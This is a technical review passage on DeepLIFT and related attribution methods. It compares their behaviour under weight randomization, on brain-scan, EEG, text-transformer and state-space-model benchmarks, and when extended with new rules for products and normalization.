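If $a=b=1$ and both are 0 on the reference, DeepLIFT and IG give each half a total score of 0.5. Raising $a$ to 1.2 and lowering $b$ to 0.8 changes the output only from 1 to 1.04, but the halves' scores change to 0.72 and 0.32. If each unit sums 10,000 pixels with weights of ±0.01, changing every pixel by 0.002 can shift $a$ and $b$ by this much.

The new scores are correct for the new input, because the left half now contributes more of the output. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly point out that saliency correctly measures the network's local sensitivity both before and after an attack. They attribute the change in the saliency map to the network and suggest training networks to be less nonlinear. Lin and colleagues later found that limiting how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes also makes removal-based attributions more stable.

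## Do DeepLIFT's scores depend on what the network has learned?

DeepLIFT's scores change when researchers randomize a network's weights, even if they randomize only the last layers. The scores of several similar backward methods barely depend on the last layers. But in a benchmark on brain scans, DeepLIFT's scores changed less than saliency's. One likely reason is that DeepLIFT multiplies by the input's difference from the reference, which stays the same whatever the weights are.

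### Why should the scores change with the weights?

Everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights. If randomizing the weights leaves an attribution map looking the same, the map can't show what the network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how DeepLIFT's scores depend on learned weights with a linear function, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Suppose the trained weights are 3 and 1 and both inputs equal 2. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives scores of 6 and 2. If random weights of −1 and 2 replace the trained ones, the scores become −2 and 4.

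Adebayo and colleagues randomized all layers at once, one layer at a time, or in a cascade from the last layer back to the first. The cascade is the most informative because it shows which layers affect the attribution map. The last layer matters most for a classifier because it turns features into class scores, so a method that doesn't depend on it would highlight the same pixels for "cat" as for "dog".

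### How the last layers can drop out of the map

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many backward methods do ignore the last layers, and they traced the cause to matrix multiplication. Their main example is the version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. A unit $j$ with relevance $r_j$ gives each unit $i$ below it the share

$$Z^+_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\,w_{ji}h_i)}{\sum_k\max(0,\,w_{jk}h_k)},$$

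where $h_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. The shares for each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the final map is the product of these matrices and the starting relevance:

$$r_0=Z^+_1Z^+_2\cdots Z^+_n\,r_n.$$

A small invented network with two units per layer shows what happens to such a product. The first unit in each layer passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. The table compares the maps for two outputs.

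| Layers passed | Map for output 1 | Map for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the map is nearly the same for every output. Multiplying the product by another non-negative matrix replaces its columns with mixtures of those columns. The direction of a mixture lies between the directions of the columns that went into it, so the angles between the columns shrink with each layer.

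In the limit, all the columns point the same way and the product has rank one. It can then be written as $C=c\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. For any starting relevance $v$,

$$Cv=(\gamma^\top v)\,c.$$

The term in parentheses is a single number, so the later layers can only rescale the map $c$ or flip its sign. Scaling the map for display then removes any difference in size.

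Sixt and colleagues proved this for an infinite chain of non-negative matrices, if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have a limited number of layers, but convergence is fast. In a simulation modeled on VGG-16, the columns became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers slow convergence because a small kernel mixes only nearby positions.

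On a real photograph, the positive-only rule produced almost the same map from VGG-16 for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". With both maps scaled to the range 0 to 1, their absolute differences added up to 0.000371.

### Why DeepLIFT still responds to them

DeepLIFT keeps the signs of the weights. Under the Rescale rule, each layer multiplies by its weights and by the average slopes of its activations. A ReLU's average slope lies between 0 and 1, so it can't turn a negative weight positive. Because the layers' matrices can have negative entries, the columns of their product don't have to converge to a single direction. For example, every power of the matrix with columns $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ has perpendicular columns.

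Sixt and colleagues make the same point using the version of DeepLIFT that tracks positive and negative changes separately. Let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the values passed back for the two kinds of change. For a unit that has risen above its reference value,

$$r_l^+=W_+^\top r_{l+1}^+ + W_-^\top r_{l+1}^-,$$

where $W_+$ holds the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones. The second term is there because a rise in a unit with a negative weight lowers the next unit. It lets the positive and negative values influence each other.

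They checked this explanation by removing the mixing, so that $r^+$ used only $W_+$ and $r^-$ used only $W_-$. Both chains should then converge, since the product of two matrices with no positive entries has no negative entries. The altered DeepLIFT did converge, and was among the fastest of all the methods. This is good evidence that the mixing keeps the original DeepLIFT from converging.

Negative values don't always prevent convergence, though. LRP's αβ rule weights positive contributions by α and subtracts negative ones weighted by β, and it still converged with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Raising these to 5 and 4 reduced convergence on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy.

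### How similar were the maps?

Sixt and colleagues used 200 images to test a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in three ways:

- They explained a random class instead of the correct one and compared the two maps by SSIM. SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others, including DeepLIFT.
- They randomized the weights from the last layer to the first. The methods split into the same two groups, and the converging methods still had an SSIM close to 1 after some of the convolutional layers had been randomized.
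- They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point the same way. It reached at least 0.99 for every modified backward method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, although the 5-and-4 setting fell short of the others on VGG-16.

The basic LRP rule (the ε rule without the ε) equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, so the paper groups it with the gradient methods. That is why the abstract can call DeepLIFT the only exception. IG, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and occlusion also avoid the problem, because they use ordinary gradients or only the network's outputs. The result is therefore a reason to prefer DeepLIFT to some versions of LRP and to guided backpropagation, but not to IG.

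Composite LRP's lead over DeepSHAP in Mamalakis and colleagues' geoscience benchmark is also less convincing because composite LRP uses the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested a method that does this on VGG-16 and found that randomizing the last layers changed how strongly it highlighted each area but hardly changed the detail within each area. On ResNet-50, the whole map still converged.

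### Decoding mental states from brain scans

The simulated EEG study also found that DeepLIFT's maps changed greatly after randomization. A benchmark on real brain scans was less favorable to DeepLIFT. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) compared nine methods on functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. They trained convolutional networks to identify what a person was doing or feeling from a three-dimensional activity map.

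| Dataset | People | States to identify | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and rejection | 58 | physical pain, social rejection | 89.3% |
| Movement | 44 | left or right hand, left or right foot, tongue | 96.2% |
| Working memory | 44 | seeing bodies, faces, places or tools | 77.8% |

They trained ten networks per dataset and tested them on people whose scans were not used in training. The networks had three or four convolutional layers with ReLUs and one output layer. DeepLIFT used the Rescale rule, and DeepSHAP used 50 random scans as references and averaged the results. IG averaged its results for two references, an all-zero scan and the mean scan. LRP used its basic rule in the output layer and the γ rule in the others.

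To test faithfulness, Thomas and colleagues set the highest-scored voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to zero, up to half of the total. They recorded the share of voxels set to zero when accuracy first fell to chance. A smaller share meant a more faithful method.

They ran both randomization tests, one with random weights and one with shuffled labels. They trained the shuffled-label networks for 1,000 rounds, long enough to memorize many of the labels. These networks reached 76.0% to 94.9% accuracy on their training scans but stayed near chance on new ones. In both tests, they measured the similarity between maps by mutual information, which is how much can be learned about one map from the other.

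They also compared the maps with a standard statistical analysis of the scans and with a meta-analysis that drew on 13,459 neuroimaging publications.

| Method | Faithful | Sensitive to labels | Sensitive to weights | Matches other brain evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepSHAP | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Integrated gradients | yes | no | no | no |
| LRP | yes | no | no | no |
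| Gradient × input | yes | no | no | no |
| Saliency | no | yes | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | no | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no | yes | yes | yes |

The two kinds of test almost reverse each other. Only DeepSHAP did well on both, and only SmoothGrad did badly on both.

Thomas and colleagues used DeepLIFT as the baseline in their statistical comparison, so a method counted as sensitive if its maps changed clearly more than DeepLIFT's did. DeepLIFT itself could therefore only get a "no", even if its maps changed. The result shows that four other methods' maps changed clearly more than DeepLIFT's, but not that DeepLIFT failed by any fixed standard.

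The faithfulness result calls for similar caution, because replacing voxels with zero favors methods that measure contributions from zero. DeepSHAP's good result is more persuasive, since its references were real scans. Thomas and colleagues took a fall in accuracy to chance as a sign that no useful information remained, but accuracy sometimes fell below chance. The altered scans may have resembled scans of a different mental state, so a method could score well by misleading the network rather than removing the evidence it used.

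Guided backpropagation succeeded in the test by Thomas and colleagues, but that test couldn't detect the problem Sixt and colleagues had found, that the method's results don't depend on the last layer. Thomas and colleagues randomized every layer at once, including the early layers that do affect guided backpropagation.

Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP for understanding a network's decisions, and DeepLIFT when DeepSHAP takes too much computation. They write in their introduction that DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and IG all perform well in the randomization tests, but their results support this only for DeepSHAP. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022), also recommended LRP. The published paper leaves LRP out of that recommendation, although LRP got the same marks as DeepLIFT and IG.

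They recommend saliency or guided backpropagation instead for learning which brain regions are associated with a mental state. Neighboring voxels often carry the same information, and a network may need only some of them. A faithful map would then leave out regions that are active.

### EEG interfaces

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, found a similar split in faithfulness on EEG recordings for brain–computer interfaces, although they ran no randomization test. They compared DeepLIFT, using the Rescale rule and a reference of zero, with IG, LRP, gradient × input, saliency, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. Deconvolution passes back only positive gradients at each ReLU, whether or not the unit was on.

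They trained two convolutional networks, EEGNet and InterpretableCNN, on three tasks: identifying which movement a person was imagining, detecting the brain's response to an error, and detecting drowsiness in drivers. They explained 900 to 1,100 recordings per task and ran two tests:

- **Sensitivity test.** They adapted Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-$n$ test, which correlates summed scores with changes in output, by setting a short stretch of one channel to zero instead of random points.
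- **Deletion test.** They set points to zero, 1% at a time, and recorded the probability of the predicted class.

DeepLIFT, IG, LRP and gradient × input performed about equally well, with median correlations from 0.4 to 1, depending on the task and network. On the deletion test, the probability fell below 0.2 before 10% of the points were deleted. The other three methods had median correlations mostly around 0, and in most conditions they did no better than random scores.

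Saliency is at a particular disadvantage on EEG data because it ignores the sign of an input's effect. Voltages swing above and below zero, so zeroing two points with the same weight can move the output in opposite directions. As in the brain scan study, the test also replaced inputs with zero, the same value DeepLIFT used as its reference.

Even with the four better methods, the quality of the maps varied with the network. In one example, the maps for EEGNet and InterpretableCNN showed similar patterns, but the scores correlated with the output changes at 0.74 to 0.89 for EEGNet and only 0.09 to 0.59 for InterpretableCNN. Removing InterpretableCNN's highest-scored channel raised its confidence from 0.60 to 0.98. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend testing each map separately.

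### Why can maps look alike after randomization?

Multiplying by the input can make two maps similar even when the networks have nothing in common. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and the reference is black. DeepLIFT gives every black pixel a score of zero in both networks. If the two networks' multipliers are independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the signed scores have an expected correlation of 0. But the absolute scores have a correlation of about 0.58, because both maps are zero at the same black pixels.

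The test's result can therefore depend on whether researchers keep the signs. This may also have worsened DeepLIFT's result in the brain scan study, because two maps can share mutual information when their large and small scores are in the same places, even if the signs are unrelated.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect for IG on an Inception image network. They computed IG with and without the factor $x-x'$ and randomized the network layer by layer, starting from the last. SSIM was almost half as high without the factor. Rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions as soon as they randomized the last layer. So standard IG looks insensitive to the weights when measured by SSIM, but fully sensitive when measured by rank correlation.

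The researchers argue that the same applies to DeepLIFT, since it uses the same factor. They also show that, without the factor, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP maps change when the weights do, but they measure the similarity only for IG.

The choice of measure also mattered in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which found more similarity after randomization with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation for a vision transformer variant. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, SSIM and a correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the edges in each map.

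Similarity caused by the input isn't always a fault. A pixel that equals its reference value can't contribute to the difference in output, whatever the weights are, so DeepLIFT correctly gives it a score of zero in both networks. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare maps with and without the factor. This is a useful check, but without the factor the scores are slopes rather than contributions, and they no longer add up to the change in output.

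The problem was much smaller for text. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, the new maps from both versions of IG had a median cosine similarity to the originals near zero. A word's score is a sum of terms, one for each of the many numbers that represent the word. Positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

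### What does passing or failing establish?

The result can also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because it is the only thing there, and a trained network should respond to it too. Similar maps from the two networks are then no evidence against the attribution method.

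Some tasks were designed so that the correct attribution map should differ from a random network's map. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the shape. A third task used pairs of ImageNet photographs in which only one photograph determined the label.

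Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks on these tasks, although guided backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example maps and didn't test DeepLIFT. Like Thomas and colleagues, they compared trained networks with fully random ones, so their result doesn't refute Sixt and colleagues' finding about the last layers. Part of guided backpropagation's original failure also came from a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug kept the method's maps identical when the early layers changed.

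Full randomization is an easy test to pass. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed it on a synthetic dataset, so the test didn't distinguish between them. Cascading randomization is more demanding, and DeepLIFT's result on it shows that the last layers affect its maps.

Passing the randomization test doesn't establish that the maps are correct. If a programming error reversed the sign of every DeepLIFT score, the correlation between the maps before and after randomization would not change. The method would still pass, even though its maps would show evidence for a class as evidence against it.

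## Does DeepLIFT's rank hold in recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models?

DeepLIFT's good results on convolutional networks don't carry over reliably to networks that multiply signals together. On recurrent networks, its scores are no longer guaranteed to sum to the change in output from the reference input, and it has trailed integrated gradients (IG) by a wide margin. On transformers, its rank depends heavily on the task and the metric. An extended version with rules for multiplication ranked first in a 2026 test on a state-space model, but most of its lead over IG came from a rule borrowed from LRP.

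### What happens when two signals multiply?

DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums with fixed weights and activations with a single input. Some widely used networks contain other kinds of steps:

- **Recurrent networks** read a sequence one item at a time. The LSTM, a common type, uses gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it passes.
- **Transformers** use attention, which takes a weighted average of the vectors for all the words. The network computes the weights from the same words. Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their spread.
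- **State-space models** carry a memory along a sequence. In recent versions, the input controls how quickly the memory fades and what enters it.

In all of these, both factors of a product can depend on the input, so DeepLIFT needs a way to split the change in the product between them. Ancona and colleagues used the ordinary gradient at such steps, as DeepLIFT's public code did in September 2017. They gave a small function for which this fails:

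$$h=\max(0,\,x_1-1)\cdot\max(0,\,x_2).$$

At the input $(3,2)$ both factors equal 2, so the output is 4. At the reference $(0,0)$ both factors and the output are 0. The Rescale slope of the first factor is ⅔, because it rises by 2 while $x_1$ rises by 3. The slope of the second factor is 1. The ordinary gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which is 2 in both cases. The scores are therefore

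$$3\times\tfrac23\times2=4\quad\text{for }x_1,\qquad 2\times1\times2=4\quad\text{for }x_2.$$

They add up to 8, twice the actual change in the output. IG gives 8/3 and 4/3, which add up to 4.

The reason is clear from how a product $ab$ changes. If $a$ moves from $a^0$ by $\Delta a$ and $b$ moves from $b^0$ by $\Delta b$, then

$$\Delta(ab)=b^0\Delta a+a^0\Delta b+\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

The last term is nonzero only when both factors change. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the input gives $b\,\Delta a+a\,\Delta b$, which counts that term twice. In the example the term is $2\times2=4$, which equals the excess. Using the gradient at the reference would omit the term and here give both inputs a score of 0.

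Giving each factor half of the joint term corrects the total. The scores in the example become 2 and 2, which are also the Shapley values. IG gives $x_1$ more because the first factor stays at zero for the first third of the path and rises only after that, when the second factor is larger.

The error can build up in a recurrent network. For example, when a signal rises from 0 to 1 and passes through a gate that opens from 0.5 to 0.9, the output rises by 0.9. The gradient rule assigns 0.9 to the signal and another 0.4 to the gate, for a total of 1.3. If the signal passes through ten such gates in a row, the rule assigns the full final output to the signal and another 44% of it to each gate, so the scores add up to more than five times the actual change in output.

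In 2017, Ancona and colleagues found a matching failure in practice. On an LSTM that classified film reviews of up to 500 words, DeepLIFT's scores diverged from IG's and were no longer meaningful. They advised against using this version of DeepLIFT on networks with multiplicative interactions. They also pointed out that other researchers had made LRP work on LSTMs by adding a special rule for products, so the problem is the missing rule rather than passing scores backward.

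### Attention and layer normalization

Attention has the same problem with products, because it multiplies weights by word vectors and both depend on the text. It also uses a softmax to turn raw attention scores into weights that sum to 1, and the Rescale rule doesn't fit that step. If two words both have a raw score of 0 on the reference, each gets a weight of ½. If the second word's score rises to $\ln3$ on the actual input, the weights become ¼ and ¾. The first word's weight has fallen by ¼ although its score hasn't changed, so Rescale would have to divide −¼ by 0.

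One solution is to break the softmax into simpler steps. The exponential of the second word's raw score rises from 1 to 3, the sum of the exponentials rises from 2 to 4, and its reciprocal falls from ½ to ¼. Rescale can handle the exponential and the reciprocal, the Linear rule can handle the sum, and splitting the joint term can handle the final product. The second word's raw score then correctly gets −¼ for lowering the first word's weight.

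Layer normalization can give an input zero gradient even when it contributes to the output. If a layer contains only the values 3 and 1, subtracting the mean gives +1 and −1, and dividing by the standard deviation, which is 1, leaves them unchanged. Any other pair with a larger first value gives the same result, so the gradient is zero. With a reference of $(0,0)$, the first normalized value has risen from 0 to 1, but the ordinary gradient attributes none of that rise to either input. Gradients fail in the same way in the alarm network.

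In a larger layer the individual gradients usually aren't zero, but with a zero reference the scores for each normalized value still add up to zero. This is because multiplying all the inputs by the same number doesn't change the normalized values, apart from a tiny constant's effect in preventing division by zero. The problem is less extreme in real transformers if other signals, such as a word's position, keep the layer's reference values away from zero.

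These examples matter for software that, like PyHealth, uses ordinary gradients wherever it has no special rule. Two packages that offer DeepLIFT for transformers could give different scores because they treat attention or normalization differently. A user can detect some of these problems by checking whether the scores add up to the output minus the reference output.

### DeepLIFT on BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa

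In 2023, Zhao and Aletras compared DeepLIFT with IG, gradient × input and two attention-based methods on transformers that classify text. One attention method used the attention weights as scores, and the other multiplied them by their gradients. DeepLIFT and IG both used a zero word vector as the reference.

The table shows how often each method got a better result than random scores, as a percentage averaged over four tasks.

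| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 40.4 | 40.0 | 52.5 | 47.9 |
| Attention × gradient | 40.5 | 38.3 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| Gradient × input | 35.8 | 30.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 42.8 | 36.8 | 51.6 | 46.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 37.2 | 29.4 | 56.1 | 44.1 |

DeepLIFT was first on soft comprehensiveness, fourth on ordinary comprehensiveness and last on both versions of sufficiency. IG beat it on three of the four metrics. Many of the figures are below 50%, perhaps partly because of ties. The metrics count any rise in the predicted probability as no change, so a real and a random attribution can both score 0, and a tie doesn't count as a win.

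DeepLIFT's one first place came from a single task. The next table breaks down soft comprehensiveness.

| Task | Network | DeepLIFT | IG | Gradient × input | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short texts | BERT | 56.2 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| Topics of news articles | BERT | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Results of medical trials | SciBERT | 63.3 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 63.2 |
| Reading comprehension | RoBERTa | 40.0 | 41.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |

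On the sentiment task, DeepLIFT led by more than 15 points, but on the other three tasks, all the methods were within about 2 points of one another. Without the sentiment task, DeepLIFT's average would be 56.0%, behind gradient × input and attention. The use of BERT can't explain the lead, since the news task also used it.

DeepLIFT's result on the sentiment task is also odd because it was best on one soft metric and worst on the other. It won only 34.7% of comparisons on soft sufficiency, while the other methods won about 50%. Larger scores improve both metrics, so differences in score size can't by themselves explain this result.

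Transformers also make removal tests harder to interpret, because each layer mixes information between words. In one medical abstract about the blood-pressure drug aliskiren, DeepLIFT's top 20% of tokens included the drug's name but also many repeats of words such as "from" and "in". Zhao and Aletras suggest that these words scored highly because they stood near informative ones. Removing the top 20% gave a comprehensiveness of 0.813, slightly worse than the 0.853 for a random selection. The random selection contained fewer repeats, so it may have removed a wider range of information.

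### LSTMs and transformers on the same texts

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same IMDb film reviews and AG News articles, so attribution methods can be compared across networks without changing the text. They ranked nine methods on each of ten faithfulness metrics, then averaged each method's ranks.

The DeepFaith paper introduces a method of the same name, which trains a separate transformer to produce attributions in one pass. The transformer learns from the attributions of existing methods, including DeepLIFT, that did reasonably well on the same ten metrics. A second training goal rewards scores whose sums correlate with changes in the output, which several of the metrics measure directly. DeepFaith's top average rank is therefore unsurprising, and the comparison between the older methods is more useful.

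| Network and data | DeepLIFT, mean rank | IG, mean rank | DeepLIFT, deletion | IG, deletion | Occlusion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | 6.1 | 3.3 | 0.442 | 0.167 | 0.169 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.599 | 0.307 | 0.210 |
| LSTM, news | 7.9 | 4.9 | 0.568 | 0.375 | 0.122 |
| Transformer, news | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.474 | 0.545 | 0.163 |

Lower values are better in every column. DeepLIFT ranked about three places behind IG on both LSTMs, which fits what Ancona and colleagues had found eight years earlier. The gap was smaller on the transformers, mainly because IG did worse there. DeepLIFT was in the bottom three of nine on all four tasks.

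The news results need extra caution because IG and saliency have identical values, to three decimal places, on at least eight of the ten metrics for both networks. Two such different methods are unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures may be a mistake. The film-review results don't have this problem, and there IG and occlusion both clearly beat DeepLIFT at deletion.

Something other than multiplication also affected DeepLIFT's rank. Guo and colleagues also tested two feed-forward networks on tabular data, where one would expect DeepLIFT and IG to be similar. DeepLIFT ranked well ahead of IG on a wholesaler's sales data (2.3 against 5.2) but behind it on health data (4.4 against 2.8).

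### Three networks on the same eye scans

The same study included three image networks trained on retinal scans, with both the data and the networks taken from LATEC, a larger benchmark. One of them, DeiT, is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a text transformer processes words. The other two, EfficientNet and ResNet, are convolutional networks. The study compared 15 methods, and DeepLIFT and IG both used a reference of zero.

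| Network | DeepLIFT, mean rank | IG, mean rank | DeepLIFT, insertion | IG, insertion | DeepLIFT, deletion | IG, deletion | Metrics on which DeepLIFT beat IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 5.8 | 7.8 | 0.784 | 0.858 | 0.384 | 0.449 | 7 of 10 |
| EfficientNet | 7.8 | 7.6 | 0.847 | 0.347 | 0.362 | 0.259 | 5 of 10 |
| ResNet | 8.1 | 4.8 | 0.932 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.250 | 3 of 10 |

DeepLIFT ranked fifth on DeiT, seventh on EfficientNet and tenth on ResNet. It therefore ranked highest on the transformer, the network with the most steps that its original rules don't cover. A rank also depends on how the other methods score, so this isn't evidence that DeepLIFT handles attention correctly. DeepLIFT's own deletion and insertion scores were better on ResNet than on DeiT, but most competing methods' deletion scores improved more.

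The choice of metrics also affects the ranks. On ResNet, DeepLIFT did much better than IG on insertion but worse on deletion. Three of the ten metrics (deletion, region perturbation and iterative removal of features) gave almost the same information. For DeepLIFT on ResNet, region perturbation and iterative removal of features were both 0.683, and one minus the deletion score was 0.692. The average rank therefore counts roughly the same result three times, which favors IG on ResNet and DeepLIFT on DeiT.

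These ranks can be very unstable. KernelSHAP ranked second of 15 on DeiT and thirteenth on ResNet, but it used only ten samples per image, as did LIME. A regression on ten masks can determine at most ten separate scores, while the study divided each image into 196 patches for its own explainer. Other comparisons used thousands of samples for KernelSHAP, so its results here are weak evidence about the method and add noise to the other methods' ranks.

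IG's advantage on ResNet seems to be more than chance, because it also appeared on ImageNet photographs, where the average ranks were 5.4 for IG and 8.4 for DeepLIFT. On DeiT, DeepLIFT's advantage disappeared on ImageNet, where its average rank was 7.0 and IG's was 6.4. Readers can't check the detailed ImageNet figures for DeiT, because the published table exactly repeats the eye-scan results for EfficientNet.

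The ResNet results differ from those in *Playing the Network Backward*, where DeepLIFT beat IG on both removal tests. IG used a black reference in that comparison, whereas here both methods used the same reference. This is consistent with IG having done worse there because of its reference rather than the method itself.

DeepLIFT was still faster than IG on transformers. On DeiT, it took about 15 milliseconds per image, while IG took 95. On a text transformer, it took less than 1 millisecond, while IG took 58.

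### Extending DeepLIFT to a state-space model

If missing rules cause DeepLIFT's problems, adding them should help. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, tried this for VMamba, a state-space model for images. VMamba arranges the features of an image into sequences along four scan directions and processes each sequence step by step:

$$h_t=e^{\tau_tA}\,h_{t-1}+\tau_tB_tu_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t+Du_t.$$

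Here $u_t$ is the feature at step $t$, $h_t$ is the memory and $y_t$ is the output. The network computes $\tau_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the image to control how fast the memory fades, what enters it and what the network reads from it. $A$ and $D$ are fixed weights.

MambaLIFT keeps the Linear and Rescale rules where they apply and adds rules for the other steps.

**Products of two factors.** Each factor gets its own change times the average of the other factor's values on the reference and the input:

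$$R_a=b^0\Delta a+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b,\qquad R_b=a^0\Delta b+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

This is the equal split that gave 2 and 2 in Ancona and colleagues' example.

**Products of three factors.** The term $\tau_tB_tu_t$ multiplies three changing values. Each pair of factors shares its joint term equally, and all three share the last one:

$$R_a=b^0c^0\Delta a+\tfrac12c^0\Delta a\Delta b+\tfrac12b^0\Delta a\Delta c+\tfrac13\Delta a\Delta b\Delta c.$$

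If the three factors rise from 1 each to 2, 2 and 3, their product rises by 11. The scores are about 3.17, 3.17 and 4.67, which add up to 11.

For layer normalization, MambaLIFT treats each normalized value as the product of a deviation from the mean and a scale shared by the whole layer. Suppose a value's deviation rises from 1 to 4 while the scale falls from 1 to ½, so the normalized value rises from 1 to 2. MambaLIFT attributes +2.25 to the deviation and −1.25 to the scale. It then passes the −1.25 back to all the values in the layer, because together they determine the scale.

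For convolutions, MambaLIFT departs from DeepLIFT and adapts LRP's γ rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's overall change. If two contributions are +5 and −3 and $\gamma=0.15$, the rule increases the first to 5.75, then rescales both to about +4.18 and −2.18 so that they still add up to 2. This reduces the cancellation between them.

### How much better was MambaLIFT?

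Kakati and Puhan used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to choose settings and another 1,000 for the final test on two versions of the network, VMamba-T and the larger VMamba-B. MambaLIFT averaged its scores over four random-noise references.

The test ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores and replaced 10% of the image at a time with the average color. It did this once from the highest-ranked pixels down and once from the lowest-ranked up, and compared the areas under the two curves of the class logit:

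$$\Delta A_F=A_F^{\text{lowest first}}-A_F^{\text{highest first}}.$$

A high value means that replacing the top pixels lowered the logit much more than replacing the bottom ones.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| IG, average-color reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| IG, four noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
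| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLRP adapts LRP to this family of networks. It treats $\tau_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ and the normalization scale as constants, so all the credit goes to the signal they act on instead of being split between the factors of each product.

MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP by 0.28 on VMamba-T (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), an improvement of about 7%, and by 0.09 on VMamba-B (0.03 to 0.16), an improvement of about 3%. When Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with a blurred version of the image, MambaLIFT no longer met their standard for being better on either network, and on VMamba-B the two methods were equivalent to within 0.1. MambaLIFT's lead over IG was much larger and held with both kinds of pixel replacement, even when IG used the same noise references.

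Most of that larger lead came from a convolution rule borrowed from LRP. In the settings tests, on the images used for tuning VMamba-T, MambaLIFT scored 4.10 with $\gamma=0.15$ but only 2.79 with $\gamma=0$, which turns the rule back into DeepLIFT's Linear rule. IG with the same references scored 2.52, so the LRP rule accounts for about five-sixths of MambaLIFT's lead over IG. The same rule raised MambaLRP's score from 1.89 to 3.85.

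The new product rules change the scores, but the comparison doesn't show how much they improve faithfulness because plain DeepLIFT wasn't among the methods tested. When Kakati and Puhan left out the joint terms of the three-factor product, the scores added up to −0.7% of the change in output instead of 100%, and their rank correlation with the full method's scores was only 0.15. Assigning each joint term to whichever factor changed last restored the correct total, but the rank correlation was still only about 0.83 to 0.85. Checking the total can therefore reveal missing terms, but many different maps have the correct total.

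With the Linear rule for convolutions, the average-color, black and white references also produced different maps, despite nearly the same total change in the logit (8.94, 8.93 and 8.98). The rank correlation with the average-color map was only 0.11 for the black reference and 0.22 for the white one. The noise references gave better removal results than the average-color reference, even though the test used average color as its fill. Matching the reference to the fill guarantees the best order in a linear model, but it didn't help here.

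Kakati and Puhan also tested whether a mechanism's score predicts how the logit changes when that mechanism alone is reset to its reference value. The rank correlation between score and change was 0.29 for the image features entering the memory and slightly negative for the memory itself. With noise references, the memory received 30% of the total credit on average, but resetting it throughout the network raised the logit. The scores divide the prediction among the mechanisms but don't show what would happen if one of them failed.

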